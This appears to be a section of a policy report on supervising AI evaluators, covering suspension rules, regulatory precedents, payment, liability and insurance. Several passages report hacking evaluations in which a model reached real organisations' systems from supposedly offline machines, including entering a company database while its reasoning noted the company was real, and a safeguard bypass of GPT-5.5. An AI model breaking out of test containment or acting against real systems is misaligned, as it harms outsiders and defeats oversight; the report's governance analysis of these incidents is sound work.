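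| Partial suspension | One kind of test endangers outsiders or gives unreliable results | An incident or failed check in that kind of test | Hearing before the suspension, or within 7 days of an emergency order | Yes, if outsiders are in immediate danger |
| Full suspension | The fault affects something all the tests share, or the evaluator withholds records needed to rule that out | The same fault in several kinds of test, or a documented refusal | As for partial suspension | Yes, if a narrower order wouldn't protect outsiders |
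| Withdrawal | Deliberate deception, lost independence, or failure to repair a serious fault in the time allowed | Records and testimony strong enough to survive an appeal | Full hearing, then an appeal to a court | No, because a suspension can protect people in the meantime |

Suspension should depend on what could go wrong next, and withdrawal mostly on whether the regulator can ever trust the evaluator again. The regulator may need to suspend an honest evaluator immediately if it has a dangerous fault, while an evaluator that faked its network checks could deserve withdrawal even if no model ever got out.

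Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or withdrawing the licence. The agency can skip this step if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

A regulator that suspends an evaluator before a hearing still has to hold one soon afterwards. In 1976 New York suspended a harness-racing trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a stimulant. The US Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had violated his rights because the law didn't guarantee a prompt one afterwards. During a 15-day suspension, a small evaluator could lose a job worth a large share of its income. An emergency order should therefore expire after 14 days unless the regulator justifies it at a hearing.

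A regulator has enough evidence for an emergency order if an inspector reaches the internet from a test machine that is supposed to be offline. A doubtful score seldom justifies one, because the regulator can tell clients not to rely on the score while it hears the evaluator's side.

The regulator also has to publish its grounds for suspension in advance. NPR notes that outside evaluators currently work without a uniform set of rules, so they cannot know what would get them suspended.

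### How EU states suspend a notified body

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation that followed the PIP scandal, also sets out what happens when a notified body fails. The procedure described here is from the original text.

A national authority can restrict or suspend a notified body's designation, or withdraw all or part of it, if the body no longer meets the requirements, neglects its obligations or hasn't made the corrections the authority asked for. The choice depends on how serious the failure is. A suspension can last up to a year and be renewed once. The authority immediately tells the European Commission and the other member states, and the notified body has 10 days to tell the manufacturers concerned. If a member state won't act against a failing body, the Commission can do so itself.

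The authority must then assess the effect on certificates the body has already issued and report within three months. It makes the body suspend or withdraw any certificate it should never have issued.

When an insulin pump maker's notified body is suspended, for example, the pump's certificate stays valid if the authority confirms within a month that the suspension raises no safety issue for the pump, and sets out how and when the body will fix its problems. The certificate also stays valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension, and says whether the body can still monitor existing ones. If it can't, the pump maker has three months to show that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

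Withdrawal is harder on the manufacturer. The certificate stays valid for nine months only if a national authority confirms that the pump has no safety issue and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility immediately. The new body must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The authority can extend the certificate by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

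An AI regulator should likewise decide separately about future tests and past results. Suspending an evaluator from hacking tests wouldn't make its earlier biology results wrong. A notified body can take over another's certificate, but a new evaluator could take over an old AI result only if it had access to the same model version and the original records.

### How the FCC removes test laboratories

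The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on private laboratories to test phones, cameras and other radio equipment. Separate certification bodies then review the test results and approve the products. In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules to remove laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, a category that includes China.

Under the rules published in the Federal Register (2025), the FCC must withdraw recognition from a laboratory that a prohibited entity owns, controls or directs. A 10% stake is enough to require withdrawal. The FCC must also withdraw recognition if the laboratory gives false ownership information or none. It must notify the laboratory in writing and allow at least 30 days for a reply.

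The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) describes how the agency removed CTTL, a Beijing laboratory that had contributed to thousands of equipment certifications since 2007. The FCC sent notice on 8 September 2025, and CTTL replied on 14 October. Ten days later the FCC opened formal proceedings and gave CTTL another 35 days to respond. CTTL confirmed that the Chinese state owned it, but argued that the FCC had no evidence of poor work or a security breach. The FCC withdrew its recognition on 12 February 2026, with immediate effect. It rejected any tests done after that date but didn't cancel earlier ones.

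The case took 157 days even though the two sides agreed on the decisive fact. A dispute over whether an evaluator's barriers are strong enough could easily take longer. The FCC's rule for laboratories doesn't mention suspension, so a laboratory presumably keeps its recognition while the case goes on. Letting an evaluator keep its recognition during a case would be too risky when its test machines might be connected to the internet.

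By 9 June 2026 the FCC had withdrawn recognition from laboratories or denied it to applicants in 23 cases under the ownership rules, according to its *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Proposal Would End Chinese Labs’ Role*, a press article reposted by tuzarapost (2026), gives a total of 29 by October, which FCC documents don't clearly confirm. On 13 November the FCC removed another laboratory, the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC, according to *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026). The total is therefore probably about 30, including refusals.

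The Shenzhen laboratory argued that its Chinese state shareholder owned only 15% and didn't run the business. The other owner appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC didn't have to decide who was in control, because 15% was over the limit. Clear ownership limits like this are easy to apply, but they don't screen for competence, so they can remove a competent laboratory or leave an incompetent one in place.

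The FCC has also begun to pursue false results. In June it opened a case against SLG-CPC, a laboratory whose identical test reports supported 33 product approvals, often for completely different products. In July it opened another against Shenzhen STS, which had used the same report for a smartphone, a car diagnostic system and wireless earbuds, according to Mondaq's *FCC Launches First National Security Drone Revocation Proceeding, Separately Targets Test Lab* (2026). Both laboratories blamed careless paperwork.

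The FCC's rules for certification bodies are a better model for AI. The FCC first asks the body in writing to explain and correct the problem. It can then require the body to get FCC guidance on every application for at least 30 days, normally after 30 days' notice but sooner for good cause. It can also limit the kinds of equipment the body may certify, or withdraw recognition, usually after giving the body 60 days to reply. Existing certificates stay valid unless the FCC specifically cancels them. Supervised work for an AI evaluator would be similar to the period of FCC guidance.

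The FCC's removal of laboratories has "reduced the supply of testing", according to its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), which creates a faster review for some products tested in the United States or partner countries. In October 2026 the FCC decided to stop recognising any laboratory outside those countries. China had handled 82.3% of the testing in the previous year, so the FCC delayed the change until 1 December 2028, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026). Some laboratories may leave before then because they see no point in renewing.

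### Arthur Andersen

In 2001 five accounting firms audited nearly all of America's largest companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt that December after hiding its debts. Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. The Justice Department indicted the whole firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen stopped auditing them by the end of August.

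Clients had started leaving Andersen well before the verdict. The firm audited more than 2,000 public companies and employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. Little of the firm remained by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

The SEC had to help the stranded clients by letting those that couldn't get an audit in time file unaudited accounts by the usual deadline and audited ones up to 60 days later. Most of these clients found new auditors, and in 2003 the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the loss of a fifth big firm had yet weakened price competition. But the four remaining firms audited 78% of American public companies.

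The longer-term harm was that authorities had more reason to go easy on the remaining firms. In 2005 prosecutors investigated one of them, KPMG, for selling illegal tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, and the prosecutors, probably with Andersen in mind, agreed to defer the criminal case.

In 2001, the year before Andersen collapsed, the SEC fined it $7 million over its audits of the company Waste Management, a small sum for a firm of its size. A regulator that can impose only a small fine or a penalty that destroys the firm may use neither well. An AI regulator needs penalties between these extremes, especially because so few evaluators can run hacking tests.

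### A worked example of lost capacity

Suppose developers need 12 evaluations a quarter, and three evaluators can do 6, 4 and 2. Together they just meet demand. If the regulator suspends the largest, the other two can do only 6, and the backlog after *q* quarters is:

Backlog = *q* × (12 − 6)

After two quarters the backlog reaches 12 evaluations. Letting the largest evaluator return stops the backlog from growing but doesn't reduce it, because the three evaluators together can do only the 12 new evaluations due each quarter. If they manage 2 extra a quarter through overtime, they need six more quarters to catch up, so a six-month suspension disrupts testing for two years.

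Now suppose that 2 of the largest evaluator's 6 evaluations are network-connected cyber tests, and that the regulator suspends only those.

| Response to the largest evaluator | Evaluations lost per quarter | Backlog after two quarters | Further quarters needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Suspension of network-connected cyber tests | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Supervised work that slows it by a sixth | 1 | 2 | 1 |

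Partial suspension looks much better here, but the table treats all evaluations as interchangeable. If neither of the other evaluators can run network-connected cyber tests, developers lose all of those tests, and spare capacity for biology tests doesn't help them. Demand would also change in practice, since developers might postpone a model or test it themselves.

The regulator would need to define "network-connected" carefully. Irregular's faulty tests were supposed to be offline, so an order that covered only tests labelled as connected would have let them continue. The order should cover every hacking test on a machine that can reach the internet, however the test is labelled. The evaluator could then resume a test as soon as an inspector confirmed that the machines used for it could not reach the internet.

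Suspending the largest evaluator takes three times as much testing capacity away from developers as suspending the smallest for the same fault. A regulator shouldn't let a dangerous test continue for that reason, though it will be tempted to treat the largest evaluator more gently. It can limit the lost capacity, for instance by letting the suspended evaluator's staff run their tests on another accredited evaluator's machines. This would work if the fault was in the machines, but not if the staff were careless or dishonest.

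### Should model releases wait?

Developers will press the regulator to reinstate a suspended evaluator too soon if their releases have to wait for it. Letting releases go ahead without the evaluator avoids that pressure, but it also frees developers from a test they may have disliked.

When tests were missing, governments and developers have sometimes delayed a release and sometimes gone ahead. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites an Axios report that this was partly to give the government time to finish its testing framework. OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-5.5, even though the UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify its final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute had bypassed an earlier version after six hours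 of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but outsiders couldn't confirm this.

A reasonable rule would let a developer either wait for a missing test or release the model with the safeguards it would need if the test had gone badly. If a hacking test is missing, for example, the developer could limit the riskiest functions to approved customers. It could relax the safeguards later if a completed test showed that they were unnecessary. The developer should delay the release if those safeguards don't exist or if the missing test was meant to check them.

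The SEC's treatment of Andersen's clients is a helpful precedent for temporary permission only when a developer can reverse the release. A company can correct its accounts 60 days later, and a developer can likewise restrict a model that runs on its own servers. But a developer can't take back an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so open-weight releases should wait for the test.

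Delaying a release also doesn't protect anyone from a model's use inside the company. If the missing test concerns what the model might do when it works alone, the developer should restrict internal use too.

### Conditions for return

After its July incident, the UK AI Security Institute set its own conditions for resuming its riskiest cyber tests and decided for itself that it had met them. A suspended evaluator should have to convince someone else on four points before it resumes testing.

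The evaluator has to explain the cause of the fault well enough to reproduce it in a sealed copy and then make it disappear. "Human error" isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why the next person won't make the same error. Sometimes nobody can find the cause, as when Takata studied its exploding airbags for years without a definitive answer. In such cases, the evaluator should have to replace the suspect part of its system completely and pass stricter checks before it returns.

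An outsider should try to defeat the repair. Rival evaluators understand these systems best, but they gain business if the suspension continues. Conventional security testers would be a better choice for network faults. They should test the repaired environment and a few others built by the same staff, in case the mistake was more widespread than the evaluator thought.

Before returning, a suspended evaluator must complete a look-back, in which it identifies every affected run, searches those runs for harm to outsiders, and tells clients which results are doubtful. Repeating all the doubtful tests could take much longer, and the evaluator may need its suspended machines to repeat them. It should therefore be able to return before it finishes the retests, as long as the doubtful results remain marked.

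*Probation.* The evaluator returns under supervision for perhaps six months. A quiet six months isn't strong evidence by itself. If a fault caused break-ins in 1 in 10,000 simulations, the upper limit that Irregular gave for its own incidents, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 simulations would be:

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%

It would take about 30,000 simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in. Inspectors should therefore run surprise drills and count failed isolation checks and unexplained connections, which are easier to detect than break-ins. Failing a drill would extend the evaluator's probation, and concealing a fault would reinstate the suspension.

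The regulator should also have a deadline of 10 working days to either decide on an application to return or explain in writing what is missing. Otherwise an evaluator that has fixed every problem could run out of money while it waits. The EU's two-year limit on suspensions also forces a decision eventually, but two years would be far too long for most AI evaluators.

### The ladder applied to Irregular

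If Irregular had contacted a regulator with these powers on 28 July 2026, the day after Anthropic reported its findings, the regulator would have known that Claude had reached three real organisations from machines that were supposed to be offline. It wouldn't have known the cause or which other tests had the same problem.

Those facts justify an emergency partial suspension. It should have covered all of Irregular's hacking tests on machines that an inspector hadn't confirmed to be offline, because Anthropic's three cases came from different scenarios. Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation itself, a sensible but narrower step. Many of the other tests could have resumed within days if their machines passed the check.

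A full suspension would have been justified if every Irregular test had inherited the same faulty configuration, if Irregular couldn't identify which tests had done so, or if inspectors had found open connections in machines that Irregular said it had repaired. Nothing published so far establishes any of this.

A corrective-action order alone would have been enough if inspectors had confirmed Irregular's account that one scenario was faulty and was quickly repaired. Anthropic's account makes Irregular's hard to accept, and the January case that Anthropic disclosed in September makes it harder still. Once the most dangerous tests had passed their checks, it would have been better to let Irregular work under supervision, at least until it finished its full audit and an outsider reviewed the results.

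Withdrawal would require much worse facts, such as records showing that staff knew about the open connection in January and still told clients the machines were sealed, or that someone altered the logs. There is no public evidence of either. Irregular's vague post-mortem is a reason to demand its records, but not to close its testing business.

StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular, which it describes as one of the few specialised suppliers of such tests. They may have done so because they were confident in the repair, because they lacked alternatives, or both.

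A suspension that lasted into late August might have interrupted Irregular's work on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. Under the rule proposed above, OpenAI might not have had to delay the release. Its own tests had already given it reason to rate the model Critical, so it could have applied the safeguards for that rating without waiting for Irregular's score. It would still have needed someone other than Irregular to check that those safeguards worked.

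## Who pays, supervises and bears liability for evaluators

A regulator can inspect an evaluator's machines and suspend its tests, but the evaluator will usually still depend on developers for payment and access, and could lose both if its report is critical.

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind both of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She doesn't name them, so her account is evidence that some evaluators feel this pressure, but not of how often they soften a finding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, expects developers to decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessment should go.

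According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models. It is funded mostly by donations, which it can't take from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a significant amount of free model use from the developers, both for evaluations and for its own research.

An unpaid evaluator still needs permission to see a model and to publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Groups that rely less on access have more freedom. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for the group but wouldn't threaten its existence.

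Personal ties can also create conflicts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended. Developers reply that the field has always been small. That is true, and banning everyone with such ties would leave few qualified people. Evaluators should at least disclose these ties and keep the people who have them off the work they affect.

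### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting plants there must hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with that regulator.

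The old system already had sensible rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

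The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and gave audit firms with more certified teams more plants.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
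- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29% of readings. They often chose a number just under the limit. For particles in smoke, they put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

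The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up their wastewater. The reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system came under the bonus scheme at once, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

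The failure of Gujarat's old audit system may be as relevant to AI as the success of the new one. The old system had certification, rotation and a threat of removal, but auditors still reported what their clients wanted. Accrediting AI evaluators without changing who pays them could have the same result.

### Credit ratings before and after 2010

Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could have the same problem.

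Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that a single agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and that the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

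The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power over credit rating agencies and made them easier to sue, but it left issuers paying them. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain bonds, much like the random assignment in Gujarat. The final law called for a study first, and the SEC never set up the board.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act and found no evidence that they became more accurate. The rating agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect their reputations, and their downgrades became less informative. AI evaluators under similar pressure could start calling every model dangerous, which would give regulators little help in identifying the models that are.

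### Applying this to a few developers and evaluators

Random assignment works best in a large market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and around 40 audit firms, but a handful of developers order most frontier AI tests, and very few evaluators can run hacking simulations. If three evaluators qualified, a developer would get each one about a third of the time, so both sides would still have a reason to stay on good terms. Random assignment would still help, because the developer couldn't replace an evaluator after a harsh report. It isn't possible when only one evaluator can run a test.

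Central payment should be easier to apply to AI evaluation, as should the Gujarat fund's practice of paying auditors enough to do the work. An AI fund could require and pay for 20 business days for a test that now gets four or five.

Rechecks would be harder, because if a second evaluator secretly repeated one test in five on the same model and got different results, it might be unclear which evaluator was wrong. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could encourage both to use the same method and make the same mistakes. A bonus for finding faults that the regulator had planted in the test environment would be safer.

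The effect on honesty would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, because there is no evidence that AI evaluators fabricate results on that scale. They are more likely to leave out a criticism, and a second measurement wouldn't reveal the omission.

| Payment model | What it would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays at market rates, as SB 813 allows | Quick to arrange; the developer can find a specialist | The developer can drop a critical evaluator |
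| Developers pay into a fund that chooses the evaluator | A critical report no longer costs the evaluator its fee | Developers still control access and may influence the fund |
| Fund pays and assigns evaluators at random | Developers can't shop for a lenient evaluator | Too few evaluators for some tests |
| Government pays | Independence from developers' money | Political pressure and budget cuts; developers still control access |
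| Donors pay, as with METR | Freedom to turn down a job or bad terms | Unreliable income; donors have their own views |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company spending $19 billion a year and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Siegel-Singh also supports pooled payment, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

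Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the fund's initial money. This would be quick, but the Forum's members are the companies being evaluated, and they could later threaten to stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The fund would also become the most important customer for nearly every evaluator, and an evaluator that offended the fund's managers could lose most of its income. The fund should therefore publish its reasons for choosing evaluators and let those it rejects appeal.

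A fund can't help if developers refuse access. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. Several groups would be harder to pressure than one, but giving more people and machines access to an unreleased model would increase the risk of a leak. The extra access should therefore go only to groups that meet the security criteria for accreditation. Some developers have pledged to embed evaluators among their staff, but evaluators may find it harder to criticise people they work beside every day.

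Models reached real systems from both Irregular, which developers paid, and the UK AI Security Institute, which taxpayers funded. A better payment system wouldn't have closed Irregular's open connection. A fund that paid for longer tests might reduce the time pressure that Irregular's chief executive blamed, but containment would still depend mostly on inspection.

### The American audit regulator

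After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise those auditors. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, itself supervised by the SEC, that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. By law, only two of its five members may be current or former certified public accountants.

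A levy pays for inspections of audit firms. The SEC (2026) set the levy for 2026 at $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest. An audit firm can't cut off this money if it dislikes an inspection.

The SEC can, however, and it also appoints and removes the board's members. In 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the PCAOB's chair and invited candidates for every seat, according to Ho's *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. In January the SEC (2026) announced the appointment of a new chair, who had spent forty years at EY, one of the four big audit firms, before retiring in 2019. Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* describes how that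 attempt stalled in the Senate.

The PCAOB has survived, but with less money. Its budget fell by 9.4% in 2026, and in November it approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The 2027 budget is about 12% below the 2025 one. In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

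The PCAOB may also lose some of its enforcement work. The SEC is hiring its own group to investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that this group could take over the PCAOB's leading role. The law requires the PCAOB to keep its investigations secret until it settles or decides them, and the SEC's chief accountant complains that audit firms drag out their cases to delay the publicity. An AI supervisor should be able to announce an evaluator's suspension on the day it takes effect, because other developers may be using the same evaluator.

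The audit firm KPMG hired PCAOB staff and learned in advance which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on its internal exams. An AI evaluator that knew which test machines an inspector would check could likewise fix those and neglect the others.

### Choosing a supervisor for AI evaluators

The Center for Democracy and Technology lists proposals ranging from many private verifiers to a single semi-independent testing body. Each would need someone to supervise the testers, and there are four realistic candidates.

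| Supervisor | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency, such as California's | Would have to hire or borrow most of it | Free of Washington, but exposed to large local employers | Little experience with unreleased models | Can set conditions for local developers; weak influence abroad |
| Federal office | Strongest, if it can recruit from government testing teams | Exposed to each new administration | Can handle classified material | Can make agreements with other governments |
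| National accreditation body | Knows laboratories, but needs AI security assessors | Distant from developers, but paid by the evaluators it assesses | Used to confidential visits; can't compel disclosure | Good, through agreements to recognise foreign accreditation |
| Industry body under public oversight, like the PCAOB | A levy could pay for specialists | Protected from evaluators, less so from its government overseer | Legal power to demand records; staff may leave for the industry | Can register foreign evaluators, but may need foreign consent to inspect them |

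Cross-border inspection is difficult even with legal powers. For more than a decade, China prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms there. It agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. An American supervisor would have similar leverage over Irregular through its American clients.

Protecting secrets is a bigger problem for a supervisor than for any one evaluator, because the supervisor would hold information from all of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A supervisor could adopt similar rules and avoid collecting much of this information. For example, an inspector can check whether a test machine can reach the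 internet without seeing the model.

The best arrangement would probably have an accreditation body carry out the routine assessments and give a federal office the legal power to demand records, stop dangerous tests and hear appeals. A levy on developers would fund both, at a rate fixed in law for several years so that neither developers nor a new administration could easily reduce it.

The federal office that oversees private verifiers should not run tests itself. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have given this oversight role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the US government. The draft would have provided the centre with $100 million a year for this and its other work. The centre has useful expertise, but it would be judging organisations that do similar work and might find faults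 in the centre's own tests. The July bill's separate Under Secretary could avoid this conflict of interest if the testing team reported to someone else.

Congress may not create such an office soon. Curi reports that the White House prefers to let the industry police itself, and quotes an official who said of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." California is therefore likely to supervise AI assessors first. It could compensate for its lack of expertise by accepting containment certificates from an established accreditation body.

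### What an injured outsider could claim

When supervision fails, someone has to pay for the harm. The company whose database Claude entered during the malicious-employee test had to find out what the model did, change its passwords and perhaps notify its customers. It had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular. The contract between those two may settle which of them finally bears a loss, but it probably gives the company no right to sue.

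The company could claim *negligence*, which requires showing that someone owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused its loss. It would have decent evidence on the standard of care, since Anthropic has said that both Anthropic and Irregular fell short. The type of loss would be a bigger obstacle. Courts in many American states won't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases without injury or property damage, and the cost of investigating a break-in may fall into that category. The defendants could also argue that the company's weak passwords contributed to the loss.

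Anthropic might add that Irregular was an independent contractor. In the United States, a company that hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, except in some cases of unusually dangerous work, which might well include running a hacking model with its safeguards off. Anthropic could also be liable for its own mistakes, such as telling Claude it was offline without checking whether that was true.

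*Computer-misuse law* fits these facts badly because it was written for human intruders. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, typically when their losses reach $5,000 within a year, but it generally requires intentional access without permission. In Britain, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Nobody at Irregular or Anthropic appears to have known this at the time. Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning did include the fact that the company was real, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a model's reasoning as its operator's knowledge. The legal position would change if staff read such reasoning and let the runs continue.

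*Data-protection law* could matter if the database held information about people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people harmed by unlawful handling of their data can claim compensation. Where several organisations are responsible for the same handling, each can be liable for the full amount and then recover a share from the others. But the regulation might not cover an evaluator outside Europe that never meant to deal with Europeans. The company that lost the data would have its own duties, including telling its regulator about most breaches within 72 hours of learning of them, which it can't do until someone warns it.

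The state subpoenas to OpenAI may lead to a ruling on poor containment, but OpenAI ran that test itself, so such a ruling wouldn't settle how an evaluator and its client should share liability.

### Shields for opinions, liability for accidents

Evaluators have a good argument for some protection from liability. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is safe to release, and a terrorist later uses the model to kill thousands of people. The claims could far exceed any evaluator's assets, even if its work was careful and the attack unforeseeable. Few companies would take that risk for an ordinary fee.

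Credit rating agencies reacted this way in 2010. When the Dodd-Frank Act made them easier to sue over ratings quoted in a bond's official sales documents, the big agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required some bonds' documents to include ratings, so sales of those bonds stalled. The SEC waived the requirement almost immediately and later extended the waiver indefinitely. If AI evaluators refused work in the same way, a government might have to choose between waiving a compulsory test and stopping releases.

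It therefore makes sense to shield evaluators from liability for honest, competent opinions, with exceptions for fraud and recklessness. The same argument doesn't apply to harm caused by an evaluator's own test machines, because the evaluator controls those machines and outsiders never agreed to the risk.

The FRONTIER Act's shield would cover most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which doesn't match this distinction. The 2026 break-ins were far too small to count as catastrophic, so a licensed evaluator could probably still be sued over similar ones. But if the shield also covers accidents during testing, a victim could sue over a break-in that cost $1 million but not over one that cost $2 billion. Congress should exclude such accidents from the shield.

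Strict liability would work better than negligence for these accidents. The victim would have to prove that the test caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives. It suits AI tests because the evidence of carelessness is in logs and settings that the victim can't see. The law should also state that victims can recover the reasonable costs of investigating the break-in, restoring their systems and notifying their customers.

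The developer and the evaluator should each be liable for the victim's full damages and settle their shares between themselves afterwards, so that the victim doesn't have to find out which of them was at fault before being paid. This would also give developers a reason to check an evaluator's containment, which several developers failed to do in 2026.

A drawback is that developers might demand so much control over an evaluator's machines and methods that the evaluator would no longer be independent. The law could reduce this risk by letting developers inspect the evaluator's containment measures but not influence the scoring or the report.

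### Why insurance is necessary

Liability has little effect on a company that can't afford to pay. Suppose a small evaluator has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs outsiders $100 million. Better network barriers would cost $300,000 a year and halve the chance. They are worth buying, because they would prevent an expected loss of

0.5% × $100 million = $500,000 a year

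But the evaluator can lose no more than its $10 million, so its own expected saving is only

0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 a year

It would save money by leaving the barriers out. If the law required it to carry $100 million of insurance, and the insurer could verify the barriers, installing them should lower its premium by about $500,000, which would cover their cost.

Insurers have supported inspection before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. This origin didn't guarantee good inspections forever, as one of these organisations, TÜV Rheinland, later failed to catch the PIP fraud.

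AI evaluators will be harder to insure than boilers because insurers have little accident data and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, AI risks can be global and affect many parties at once. One fault in a widely used test environment could lead to claims against several evaluators and developers together. Insurers might respond by charging very high premiums or excluding AI break-ins from coverage. Compulsory reports of defects and near misses would help them set premiums, and standard isolation checks would give them something to verify.

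In the American nuclear industry, each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and all the owners must contribute to a common fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than its policy covers. Frontier developers could set up a similar fund for accidents in outside tests. The evaluator would carry a policy it could afford, perhaps $10 million for hacking tests, and the developers' fund would pay the rest. The fund could charge developers more if they used evaluators with poor containment records.

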